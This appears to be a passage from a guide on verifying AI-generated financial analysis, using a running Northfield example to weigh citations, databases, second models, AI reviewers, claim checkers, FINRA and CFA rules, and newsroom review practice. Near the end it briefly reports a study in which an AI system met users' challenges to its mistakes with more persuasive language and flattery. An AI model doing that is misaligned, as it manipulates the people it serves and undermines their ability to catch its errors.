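Besides the accounts, a recommendation to buy depends on the share price, what other investors already expect, and how much risk the buyer can bear. A summary of Northfield's annual report contains none of these three, so it can't justify "buy" even if every claim in it is correct.

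Asking several chatbots the same question gives less reassurance than it seems to. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily recommendations by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. When all three gave a Buy or a Sell on the same stock, they all chose Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. Zhang didn't count "Hold" as a recommendation, so the models agreed less often than these figures suggest.

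Zhang calculates that three models that all recommended Buy were equivalent to only 1.03 independent advisers, so the second and third opinions added almost nothing to the first. The advice may still have had some value, because the unanimous Buys were right 7 to 9 percentage points more often than these stocks rose in general.

Irrelevant details can also change a recommendation. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes an investment experiment in which cues irrelevant to the payoff changed LLMs' recommendations, even though the models' probability estimates stayed close to correct. This is a reason to ask the system for the evidence on each side, check it, and make the decision separately.

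An investor who does this for Northfield should write down which claim the purchase depends on. If it is the 7.3% growth rate, they should then work out what the shares would be worth if revenue grew by 2.2% a year instead, and compare that with today's price.

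## What checking software can and cannot do

Checking a figure by hand takes a few minutes and checking a summary takes longer, so people may want to leave the job to software. Some aids come with the AI system, such as links to sources and a built-in calculator. Others check an answer once it is written. Many would miss the two wrong figures for Northfield from earlier, growth of 5.9% and an operating margin of 9.5%, because both come from real numbers in the company's reports.

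### Links to sources

A link can fail because the page doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two tests of the second kind of failure. In one, by Du and others (2025), the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which used 100 tasks from real use of the search product Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests score citations differently, so their results can't be compared directly. Even at 94%, a report with 50 links would contain about three that don't support the text.

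Links also cover only part of an answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) split answers into claims and compared each with the pages the system had found. The cited pages supported most of the claims that had any support. Others rested on search results the answer didn't cite, and some came from the model's memory.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) treats a missing citation as a separate fault from an unsupported claim. If a chatbot gives Northfield's growth as 5.9% and cites only the fiscal 2026 report, the missing citation is to the fiscal 2025 report, where the unrestated figure came from.

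None of the experiments described earlier compared answers with and without links, so they can't show whether links make people trust an answer more or check it less.

Precise links are the most useful. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a four-week trial of its checking system with 24 analysts at a financial firm. The analysts strongly preferred citations that named a table, row and column to citations of a paragraph, because the precise ones took seconds to check instead of minutes. Links are worth using when available, but only as a quicker way to reach the filing.

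### Databases instead of web pages

An AI system can also query a database in which each number already has a label, a period and a unit. Kim and Huang's test of 500 single-number questions, described earlier, measured how much this helps. They ran the same models with web search alone and with access to Daloopa's database as well:

| Model | Web search only | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
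| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Daloopa's much-quoted gain of 71 percentage points applies only to Claude. The other two models gained 18 and 21 points, which is a better guide to what a database adds. Kim and Huang explain that Claude's search tool returned only short extracts, while the others could open whole pages and PDFs.

Claude also tended to give up. In one case described in Daloopa's *The promise and the gap*, it found the correct $10 million forecast for Alcoa's maintenance costs, ran five more searches to confirm it, and then reported that it couldn't find the amount. Kim and Huang count that as an error, but a refusal is much less likely to mislead anyone than a wrong number.

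The test also suited the database, because all 500 questions came from it and so it always contained the answer. The researchers work for the company that sells the database, and the models they tested are no longer the latest.

Still, a gain of around 20 points is plausible, because a database keeps the system away from poor web pages. In Daloopa's earlier test, *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, ChatGPT could read SEC filings but sometimes relied on blogs and news articles. It gave the exact figure 63.8% of the time and came within 5% of it 83.1% of the time.

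Errors about periods and definitions persist because a database returns whatever matches the query, which may not be what the user meant. Confusion over periods caused 43% of the errors across all set-ups with database access. For example, one question was about the total value of timeshare contracts that Marriott Vacations sold in fiscal 2020. Agents looked under the full year, but the database stored the annual total of $656 million under the fourth quarter.

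Definitions cause the same trouble. A database could contain both Northfield's reported operating income and its adjusted figure, and would return either one accurately.

The data can also be wrong. Daloopa traces about 7% of the failures to its own data, including mislabelled series and translation errors. *AI in finance*, a 2026 review of AI tools for analysts by the consultancy Opimas, found that specialist products made sources easier to trace but couldn't determine which of two conflicting figures was right. A database is the best starting point for a plainly labelled figure, provided the user reads its label and dates.

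### Calculation in code

When a model writes a short program and runs it, the computer does the arithmetic, which prevents slips in adding or dividing. But the program would still calculate Northfield's growth as 5.9% if the model entered last year's unrestated revenue.

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) suggests how many errors code might remove. (It is a different study from *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, mentioned earlier.) Wang gave three small open models about 6,100 questions each on excerpts from S&P 500 companies' filings, and sorted the wrong answers that each model gave consistently. In 38% to 53% of these, depending on the model, the working contained the right inputs but the result was wrong. In another 27% to 38%, the model had left out a number it needed, for instance because it had read the wrong line or period.

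Code can't help with the second group. It helps with only part of the first, which includes both arithmetic slips and cases where the model chose the wrong calculation.

More complex measures carry a further risk because there may be several accepted ways to calculate them. The number of days a company holds its inventory, for example, can be calculated from its year-end inventory or its average inventory over the year. Jeremy Huang, Daloopa's chief research officer, told the trade publication A-Team Insight in *AI Agents Need Better Data, Not Bigger Models* that errors in choosing a convention arise naturally in complex calculations. The result may look plausible but be unsuitable for the comparison being made.

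It makes sense to run every calculation in code or a spreadsheet, with each input labelled, such as "fiscal 2025 revenue, restated", so the reader can concentrate on the inputs and the formula.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Wang also tested whether asking a question again helps to identify wrong answers. He repeated every question that a model had got wrong, and a sample of those it had got right, eight more times. When all eight new answers matched the first, the first answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time. When at least one differed, the first answer was wrong more than half the time. A changed answer is therefore a good reason to open the filing, though the filing is still worth checking when all the answers match.

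Asking the same question repeatedly exposes more errors in some models than in others. For about 62% of its errors, Alibaba's Qwen3 gave the same wrong answer eight times, so asking again would not have exposed them. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the share was about one in seven. Both models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

A second model from another company should make different mistakes, but both models may read the same outdated page or misunderstand the same fiscal year. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong. In the first column below, their errors are independent, and they give different figures when both are wrong. In the second, 60 of each model's errors share a cause and produce the same wrong figure, while the other 40 are independent.

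| | Independent errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models agree | 810 | 922 |
| Of these, both wrong | 0 | 60 |
| Questions on which they disagree | 190 | 78 |
| Of these, first model wrong | 100 | 40 |

If the two models' errors were independent, agreement between them would prove the answer right. With 60 shared errors, agreement reduces the chance of a mistake only from 10% to 6.5%. Disagreement is informative in both cases, because the first model is then wrong about half the time.

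Nobody knows how many errors two given products share, but there is reason to think the number isn't small. In Kim and Huang's test, models from three companies made their period errors by misreading the same labels, and Gun's four models, described earlier, all missed some of the same loan conditions.

A second model is more useful if it works from a different source. If the first searched the web, the second could work from the uploaded 10-K or the XBRL data. If their answers disagree, checking the income statement is more useful than asking a third model.

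### AI reviewers

A user can also give a model a finished document and ask it to find the mistakes. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. Some errors are obvious, such as a date of 30 February. Others are misused financial terms or contradictions, such as growth of 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in the table below it.

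GPT-4o, the best model in the main test, found 67% of the errors (its recall), but only 38% of its alarms were real errors (its precision). In one case, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a first-quarter report for 2025.

The strict marking makes the reviewer look worse than it was, because a model got credit only if it quoted the right passage and named the right type of error. GPT-4o correctly flagged the unit in "975.9 million square meters per day" but called it a formatting error, so it got no credit. A person reading that warning would probably have found the mistake. But GPT-4o may have found the planted errors more easily because it had written them itself, before experts checked them.

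Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the documents showed the opposite pattern. Between 83% and 85% of the errors they flagged were real, but they found only 44% to 61% of all the errors, depending on the type. This suggests having the model list many possible errors and a person discard the false ones.

Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms. On a small set of 56 English documents, GPT-5 had 57% precision and 50% recall, and models have improved a good deal since.

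AI reviewers are poor at checking calculations, and a spreadsheet does this better. GPT-4o found only 22% of the planted calculation errors, and 94% of its calculation alarms were false. AI reviewers also did much worse on long documents. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 60% for industry research reports and under 10% for bond prospectuses.

*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) found that models were much better at spotting altered financial text when they had the original to compare it with. An analyst who wants a model to review a note on Northfield should therefore attach the company's annual report.

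### Checking one claim at a time

FinGround, the system in the analysts' trial, checks an answer roughly as a careful person would. It splits the answer into single claims and sorts them into six types, such as numbers, dates, comparisons and calculations. It then finds the relevant passage or table cell for each claim and labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "unverifiable". For a calculated figure such as a margin, it picks one of 47 stored formulas, takes the inputs from the table and redoes the calculation. Finally, it rewrites the claims that failed the check and adds citations.

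Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its precision was 92.7% and its recall 90.2%. SelfCheckGPT, a method that queries the same model again and looks for inconsistencies, had a precision of 69.4% and a recall of 76.5%. FinGround was ahead by a broadly similar margin on all six types of claim.

Recall fell to 71.4% when the wrong number was within 5% of the right one. Northfield's unrestated revenue of 1,212,500 is only 1.3% above the restated 1,197,300, so it is the kind of error such a system often misses. Restated figures also caused 31% of the false alarms, so the system might flag the correct figure because an older report gives a different one.

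A claim can match its source and still be the wrong answer to the question. For example, a company's table of adjusted figures would support the claim "Northfield's operating margin was 9.5%", even if the question was about the unadjusted margin. On one set of questions, GPT-4o reasoning step by step made unsupported claims 18.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the full FinGround system. But FinGround's share of correct answers was only slightly higher, at 75.1% compared with 73.4%.

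The rewriting step can also introduce mistakes, as it did in 4.1% of the claims Guo and colleagues examined, so it is safer for the system to flag a claim and a person to correct it.

### False alarms and misses in 1,000 answers

FinGround's results can show what a good checker would mean in practice. Suppose it reviews 1,000 answers that each make one claim. It catches 90.2% of the wrong ones, as in the test, and wrongly flags 6.1% of the correct ones, the false-alarm rate that Guo and colleagues report from the trial with analysts. The outcome depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with:

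| Of 1,000 answers | If 10 are wrong | If 50 are wrong | If 200 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 9 | 45 | 180 |
| Wrong answers missed | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct answers flagged | 60 | 58 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are real errors | 13% | 44% | 79% |

The same checking software looks better on a system that makes more errors, because more of its alarms are then correct. When only ten answers are wrong, nearly seven in eight alarms are false, and people may start to dismiss them. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the vendor also says how many errors the test contained.

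The table may show too many false alarms. FinGround's 92.7% precision in the test implies that it wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the correct claims there. At that rate, more than 60% of the alarms in the middle column would be real.

Longer answers are more likely to be flagged by mistake, because one false alarm sends the whole answer for checking. If an answer contains ten correct claims and each has a 6.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47%, assuming the alarms are independent.

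The middle column also shows how much time the software saves. At five minutes each, checking all 1,000 answers by hand would take 83 hours, while checking the 103 flagged ones would take less than nine. If a person catches 90% of the errors they look at, checking everything leaves five wrong answers, and checking only the flagged ones leaves nine or ten. The time saved is worth the extra errors for background figures, but not for a figure that someone will trade on or put in a headline.

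### Long documents

Annual reports are much longer than the excerpts in most tests. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with questions about real filings, each paired with a correct or deliberately wrong answer that human annotators had checked. The researchers started with passages of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), then added surrounding text until some were 30,000 tokens long, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. A model had to decide whether the answer was faithful to the text.

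Ji and colleagues report that this was very hard for models without special training. In *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a software company's summary of the results, Thrift (2026) says that performance fell as the text got longer and that one small model did little better than guessing. Excluding scores affected by a flaw in the test, the best F1 was 88%. Even the longest passages were much shorter than a full 10-K, which Thrift says routinely exceeds 100,000 tokens.

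Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Detection* that wrong answers in PHANTOM average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. This difference may make PHANTOM scores too high, because a program that called every answer of more than 55 words wrong would be right about three-quarters of the time without reading the filing.

They then generated nine kinds of new wrong answers and tested an AI error detector on them. It missed 6.8% of the changed numbers and 11.1% of the time errors, but 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the errors written in PHANTOM's original style. It did not miss more errors in longer texts, contrary to Ji and colleagues' finding. The two studies used different detectors and different errors, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a commercial product.

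The detector judged 80.2% of the answers correctly. Because 89% of the answers in this test were wrong, a program that flagged every answer as wrong would have scored higher. Chen and colleagues raised the score to 95.6% with a new version, but they gave that version the correct answer as well as the filing, and a user who already had the correct answer wouldn't need a detector.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues found in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that no existing test for hallucination detectors had all the properties they considered necessary, and that tests with long source documents were severely lacking. It is therefore safer to give a detector only the few pages an answer depends on than to rely on its result for a whole report.

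### Signals inside the model

While a model writes, it produces long lists of numbers at each internal layer. Wang trained a simple statistical program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer was wrong. Wang wanted to catch the errors that a model makes consistently, which asking again can't reveal.

Wang measured how often each method would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 50%. On the questions about S&P 500 companies, the probe scored 70% to 77% among answers that stayed the same in all eight repeats. The best simple signal from the model's output, such as its own assessment of whether the answer was true, scored 55% to 62%.

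The probe is too weak to use for approving answers, but it can help decide which ones to check first. A person who reviewed the 20% of Qwen3's answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong would catch 45% of the model's errors. Choosing the same number of answers by the model's own verdict would catch 37%, and choosing them at random would catch 20%.

The probe also worked poorly when Wang trained it on one set of questions and used it on another, so each new task would need its own probe. The probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, which people using ChatGPT or Claude don't have. For now it is an option for firms that run their own models.

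### A sensible order of use

Software is most useful when it prevents errors early on, before anyone has to look for them. For an answer like the one about Northfield, this order makes sense:

1. Get the figures from the XBRL data or a curated database, with the label, dates and unit of each.
2. Calculate the growth rate and margin in a spreadsheet or in code, with every input visible.
3. Follow the links to the filing for the figures that matter most, and read the row and column headings.
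4. Ask a second model to answer from the filing itself, and investigate any difference.
5. Give the finished note to an AI reviewer or claim checker, along with the source pages.

A private investor with one question can stop after the third step, since opening the income statement is quicker than interpreting another model's assessment of the answer. The fourth and fifth steps make more sense for someone with dozens of figures and too little time to trace them all.

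A person still has to decide what the question means before the first step, because no database shows whether the investor wants Northfield's reported margin or its adjusted one. A person also has to resolve whatever the software flags. If one tool gives fiscal 2025 revenue as 1,197,300 and another gives 1,212,500, both figures are real, and someone has to read the note about the restatement to choose between them.

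Checking software is weakest at catching omissions. The earlier summary left out the purchase of Harrow Blades, and a claim checker could easily miss that, so the reader has to look for the purchase in the report.

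## Who answers for an error, and how firms and newsrooms organise review

Suppose a broker's analyst sends clients a note that gives Northfield's operating margin as 9.5%, because a chatbot used adjusted income and nobody noticed. The analyst and the broker are both responsible for that figure, and neither can blame the chatbot. Some of the texts cited on this responsibility are binding rules, but others are only advice.

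### Analysts

Many analysts have to follow the code of CFA Institute, the professional body behind the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. Its *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis* requires members and exam candidates to have a reasonable and adequate basis for any investment analysis, recommendation or action. The standard covers "preprogrammed analytical tools", which probably include AI assistants, though it doesn't mention LLMs and isn't law. Members must make reasonable efforts to test a tool's output before using it in their work, and they must understand the tool's assumptions and limits, though not every technical detail.

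CFA Institute explains the standard with invented cases. In one, Dupont maintains a credit risk model, lets its data go out of date and adds a quick fix that contains an error. Reichardt, a fund manager who barely understands the model, trades on the results. Both break the standard. By the same reasoning, a bank's technology team and the analyst who uses its AI tool could both be at fault for the same wrong margin.

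Being in a hurry is no defence. In another case, Hawke has no time to research several companies that are about to issue shares, so she estimates the prices from the companies' size and plans to justify them later. She too has broken the standard, and anyone who sends out an AI answer intending to check it later risks making the same mistake.

Analysts don't have to verify everything themselves. If senior managers have vetted a data provider, an analyst can use its data in good faith unless there is a reason to question it. A jump in Northfield's margin from 7.0% to 9.5% would arguably be such a reason. A bad result also doesn't prove that the analyst did anything wrong. In one of the cases, an adviser researched a hedge fund properly before recommending it, and so met the standard even though the fund lost 60% within six months.

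### Brokers

US brokers must also follow the rules of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires them to have written procedures designed to ensure that "purported facts" in their research are based on reliable information. Under this rule, a broker would find it hard to defend a figure that a chatbot produced without retrieving a source.

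FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* bans brokers from making false or misleading statements to investors, and from leaving out an important fact if the omission would mislead. A note that praised Northfield's 7.3% growth without mentioning Harrow Blades could break the rule, even though the number is right. This rule would still apply if the note went to only ten clients, although the research rule would not.

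A qualified senior person must usually approve a communication before it goes to more than 25 private investors within 30 days. The firm must record who approved it, when, and where the data in any table or chart came from.

These rules also cover AI. FINRA has told firms since May 2024 that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or AI wrote them. Its *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) applies the same principle to AI features in products that firms buy from other companies.

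The newest guidance, FINRA's *GenAI*, is part of an annual oversight report that came out on 9 December 2025, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). It repeats that existing rules apply to AI, but only suggests practices that firms "may want to consider", such as storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was in use and when, and having people review the results.

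Nothing on that list is compulsory. GRC Report's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes that the oversight report creates no new rules, but that FINRA will look at how firms manage AI in practice during its 2026 examinations. A broker that keeps no log of its prompts does not break a rule simply by ignoring this advice, but if a wrong margin reaches clients, the broker will find it harder to show an examiner that its supervision was adequate.

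### Journalists

Employers set newsroom rules, so the rules bind staff but give readers no legal claim. The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI* describes an early policy at the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. It banned staff from using ChatGPT to create publishable text and told them to treat AI output as unvetted source material, so a reporter still had to confirm a chatbot's answer.

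AP has since allowed its journalists to use AI for much more. Under the rules described in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), they may use it for early research, translation, document summaries, headlines and story summaries. AI still can't replace fact-checking or verifying sources, and a journalist must review every output. An earlier update made each AP journalist accountable for the accuracy and fairness of what they provide to customers.

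Individuals can be held accountable for an AI system's errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentions a reporter covering AI who lost their job in 2026 after publishing quotes that an AI system had invented.

The Motley Fool, which published the false estimate for Roadzen, accepts "ultimate responsibility" as a company for everything its system JesterAI produces, Quartz reported after the error. In an undated version of its description of JesterAI, the company also promises that a person fact-checks every article before publication. If that promise applied in August 2025, the fact-checker missed the false estimate.

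A company's promise gives readers somewhere to complain, but it doesn't identify the employee who should have looked up the estimate. The World Economic Forum (2026) assigns responsibility more clearly for its own articles. Each has an author who is accountable for it, an editor who works on it with the author, and a senior editor who takes responsibility for publishing it. For a results story, it would also help to name the person who checked the figures, because each of the three could assume that another had done it.

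### Private investors

A private investor's legal position depends on who provides the chatbot. A US broker must supervise what its chatbot tells customers. If the broker uses AI to recommend a share to a private customer, FINRA points out that Regulation Best Interest also applies. This SEC rule requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If the assistant only answers questions, as Robinhood's Cortex does, the broker probably avoids that extra duty but not the ban on misleading statements.

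FINRA's rules bind its member firms, so they don't cover a general chatbot that an investor consults directly. Someone who buys Northfield's shares because ChatGPT gave a margin of 9.5% has no broker or adviser to hold responsible for the figure, and should expect to bear any loss. The Motley Fool's statement wouldn't help much either, because it doesn't offer to compensate readers who trade on a mistake.

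### Which work needs a second person

A firm or newsroom can't have a colleague redo everything. The earlier rule for deciding how much to check also works for deciding when to involve someone else: the more an error would cost, and the harder it would be to take back, the stronger the case. For work that uses AI, the result might look like this:

| Output | When a second person checks it | What that person does |
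|---|---|---|
| Results headline or alert | Before publication | Redoes the headline figure from the earnings release |
| Research note or client presentation | Before it goes out | Redoes the figures behind the conclusion and looks for omissions |
| Spreadsheet that other work will use | Before its first use | Checks the inputs and formulas and works out one result by hand |
| Internal background note | Afterwards, for a sample | Redoes every figure in a few notes |
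| List of filings to read | Never | Nothing, because the reader will open the filings anyway |

The spreadsheet is easy to overlook because nobody outside the firm sees it. But if one analyst enters Northfield's unrestated revenue of 1,212,500, colleagues may copy the figure into notes for years.

### What the author hands over

A reviewer who gets only the finished text can do little except read it. The author should also provide:

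- the question, with the company, period, measure and basis
- the source of each important figure, with the page and row
- the spreadsheet or code behind each calculation
- the prompts, the AI's answers and the name and version of the model
- a list of what the author has not checked

People are most likely to leave out the last item, because it looks like an admission of poor work. Without it, the reviewer has to guess where to spend time. If an agent did the research, the author should also include a list of the documents it opened. FINRA warns that an agent's results can be hard to trace when a task is complicated and has many steps.

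Tian Lihui, dean of the finance school at Nankai University, proposed three similar rules for Chinese brokers after Founder Securities gave an old government meeting a new date. According to Economic Information Daily, every policy and piece of data would need a link to its original source. AI could not directly supply key fields, such as policy dates and core data, and a person would have to review them. Brokers would also log each AI edit and the employee responsible for it. The proposals are not binding.

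The source links would probably have exposed Founder's mistake, because the official page was dated 2024. They would help less with Northfield's 5.9% growth figure, because both annual reports it draws on are genuine.

The rule about key fields is more useful there, provided the firm chooses the fields well. For company accounts, the fields should include the year-end date, the unit, whether a figure is reported or adjusted, and whether the company has restated it. A person would then have to check the column heading to fill in "restated" or "original" for fiscal 2025 revenue.

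Records of edits help to explain errors, though they don't prevent them. A record would have let Founder find out whether the wrong date came from a web page, a model or a person, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### What the reviewer redoes

Good notes from the author make checking quicker, but they also lead the reviewer to repeat the author's steps. If the link for Northfield's margin goes to the reconciliation table, the reviewer will find 121,900 there, divide it by revenue and agree that the margin is 9.5%.

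For the few figures that matter most, the reviewer should find the answer before seeing the draft or the author's links. To check the reported operating margin for the year to 31 January 2026, for example, the reviewer opens the income statement, calculates 7.5% and then compares that with the draft. For the other figures, following the author's links is enough.

Anyone who disagrees with a chatbot's answer should check the filing rather than argue with the chatbot. Axios describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group staff challenged an AI system's mistakes. The more they objected, the more persuasive language the system used, including flattery.

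The reviewer should also read the finished piece as a whole. In another of CFA Institute's cases, outside specialists build the parts of a trading strategy. Each part passes its own test, but nobody tests them together, and the strategy makes huge losses. Similarly, a note on Northfield could correctly use reported income in the text and adjusted income in the chart, but readers would see two different margins for the same year.

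New information can arrive during the review. CFA Institute gives the example of a consultant who learns, before delivering a report, that one of the fund managers in it has lost most of its team. She leaves the report unchanged, which breaks the standard. A reviewer who approves a note on Monday for release on Thursday should check for new filings on Thursday morning.

### Samples and an error log

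For low-stakes work, the aim of checking a sample is to find out whether the process is going wrong, though a sample can't catch every mistake. Similarly, FINRA doesn't require firms to review in advance all material that goes only to institutional investors, provided they train their staff, document the training and follow up to check that staff apply the firm's procedures.

Errors cluster within documents, so it is better to sample whole notes at random than single figures. If one note in 20 contains an error, a sample of 20 notes has a 64% chance of including at least one faulty note, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. If only one in 100 is faulty, a sample of 60 has a 45% chance. A small team may need several months of samples before a clean result is good evidence that errors are rare.

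Each error should go into a log. An entry for the Northfield note might read: "Margin 9.5%, should be 7.5%. Adjusted income used for reported. Found by second reader, before release." The entry should also name the model and its version, because a supplier's update can change which mistakes a product makes. The log should also record the number of items checked, since five errors in 50 notes and five in 5,000 call for different responses.

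The log is most useful when someone acts on it. If half the entries involve fiscal years, for example, the team can add the year-end date to its standard prompt and to the reviewer's list. People will stop reporting errors if managers use the log mainly to assign blame.

### Correcting every copy

A publisher that syndicates its articles should know where the copies are before anything goes wrong. When it corrects an article, it can send every partner the old figure, the new figure and a request to replace the text. The Roadzen copies described earlier show why a correction on the original page isn't enough.

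The editor should search for the wrong figure the next day and again some weeks later. Searching for a figure as unusual as "48.7%" together with the company's name will find most remaining copies of the error, including summaries that never mention the original publisher. The public correction should also include the wrong figure.

A broker that withdraws a report should likewise send the correction to everyone who received the original.

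### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Axios objects that double-checking can use up the hours AI saved, and sometimes it does. Suppose AI saves an analyst two hours on a Northfield note that contains 40 figures. Checking all of them at five minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the analyst would have finished sooner without AI.

The usual reply is that the most important figures should get the most checking. The analyst could trace the five figures behind the conclusion (25 minutes), have a colleague redo them (25 minutes), confirm the dates and units of each source (5 minutes) and test three of the other figures (15 minutes). That takes 70 minutes and leaves a saving of 50. If the firm already had colleagues redo the main figures in notes written without AI, the colleague's 25 minutes aren't extra work, and the saving is 75 minutes.

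This leaves 32 figures unchecked. If each has a 3% chance of being wrong, about one error will remain in the average note. That may be acceptable when the figures are background. If it isn't, the firm should leave those figures out or find them without AI.

The most recent survey evidence comes from Macabacus, which makes software for building and checking financial models and presentations. It surveyed its own users, and Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports the main results:

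| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Believed an AI error had reached a client or internal decision-maker in the past year | 62% |
| Spent 30 minutes or more checking AI-generated work before it went to a client | 85% |
| Firms with comprehensive safeguards | 23% |

The headline on Randall's article presents as fact what many respondents only suspected. In Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client*, 46% of all respondents appear to have said that an error had "probably" reached a client, which would leave only 16% who were surer. Randall treats the figure as 46% of the 62%, which would mean that about a third of all respondents were surer.

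Macabacus has an interest in the answer, since it sells the kind of safeguards that most firms in its survey lacked. It has 75,000 users, but Randall doesn't say how many replied. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* gives a much lower figure from another survey, in which 26% of executives said errors had reached their board or an outside audience. Both results could be right, because executives may hear about fewer errors than the people who prepare the work, and the Macabacus question also covered decision-makers inside the firm.

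Randall blames the checking time on a lack of automated verification. But half an hour is not obviously too long to spend checking a client presentation, since it only allows time to trace about six figures at five minutes each. The survey results also don't show how long people spent checking before they had AI, or how much time AI saved them, so they don't establish whether checking cancels the benefit.

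### How review becomes a formality

A firm can require a second person to approve everything and still catch few errors, partly because AI increases the amount of work to review. A senior analyst with three hours a day to review notes can give four notes 45 minutes each. If the team starts producing 12, each gets 15 minutes, which is enough to redo three figures or to read the note once. The earlier evidence from FactSet's users also suggests that busy analysts are the ones whose forecasts suffer.

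Two checks can also catch fewer errors than one. An author who checks carefully might catch 90% of the errors. If the author and a reviewer each check less carefully because they rely on the other, each might catch only 60%. Together they would catch 84% if their misses were independent, and less if they tended to miss the same errors.

The people who write the drafts may also be too confident in them. In the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates said that AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of their seniors. The seniors' caution is useful only if they have time to act on it. An article in the Miami Herald argues that without proper staff training, the job of catching errors passes to more senior people, who usually have the least time.

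CFA Institute's advisory blog post *AI in Investment Management* (2025) warns that relying on AI can weaken people's skills, and recommends training teams to challenge AI output. Junior staff who never work through a reconciliation table will struggle to review one later in their careers.

Sometimes people stop checking because nobody notices whether they do. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. The workers weren't in finance, but a reviewer whose approvals nobody examines is in much the same position.

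A signature or a ticked box looks the same whether the review was careful or quick. A better record is the figure the reviewer calculated and the page it came from, such as "7.5%, income statement, p. 52". Writing this takes a few seconds longer than ticking a box, but the reviewer has to open the report to do it.

Managers can also plant known errors in a few drafts, telling reviewers in advance that they do this and removing the errors before release. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate for such errors is 60%, though with so few tests the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Some of the planted errors should be hard to spot, such as a figure the company has since restated or a missing acquisition, because catching an obvious error like revenue of $1.28 trillion is little evidence that a reviewer would catch subtler ones.

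Finally, the reviewer needs the power to hold the work back. An editor who finds an unexplained profit margin two minutes before the deadline will probably approve the story if they can't delay it or remove the sentence.
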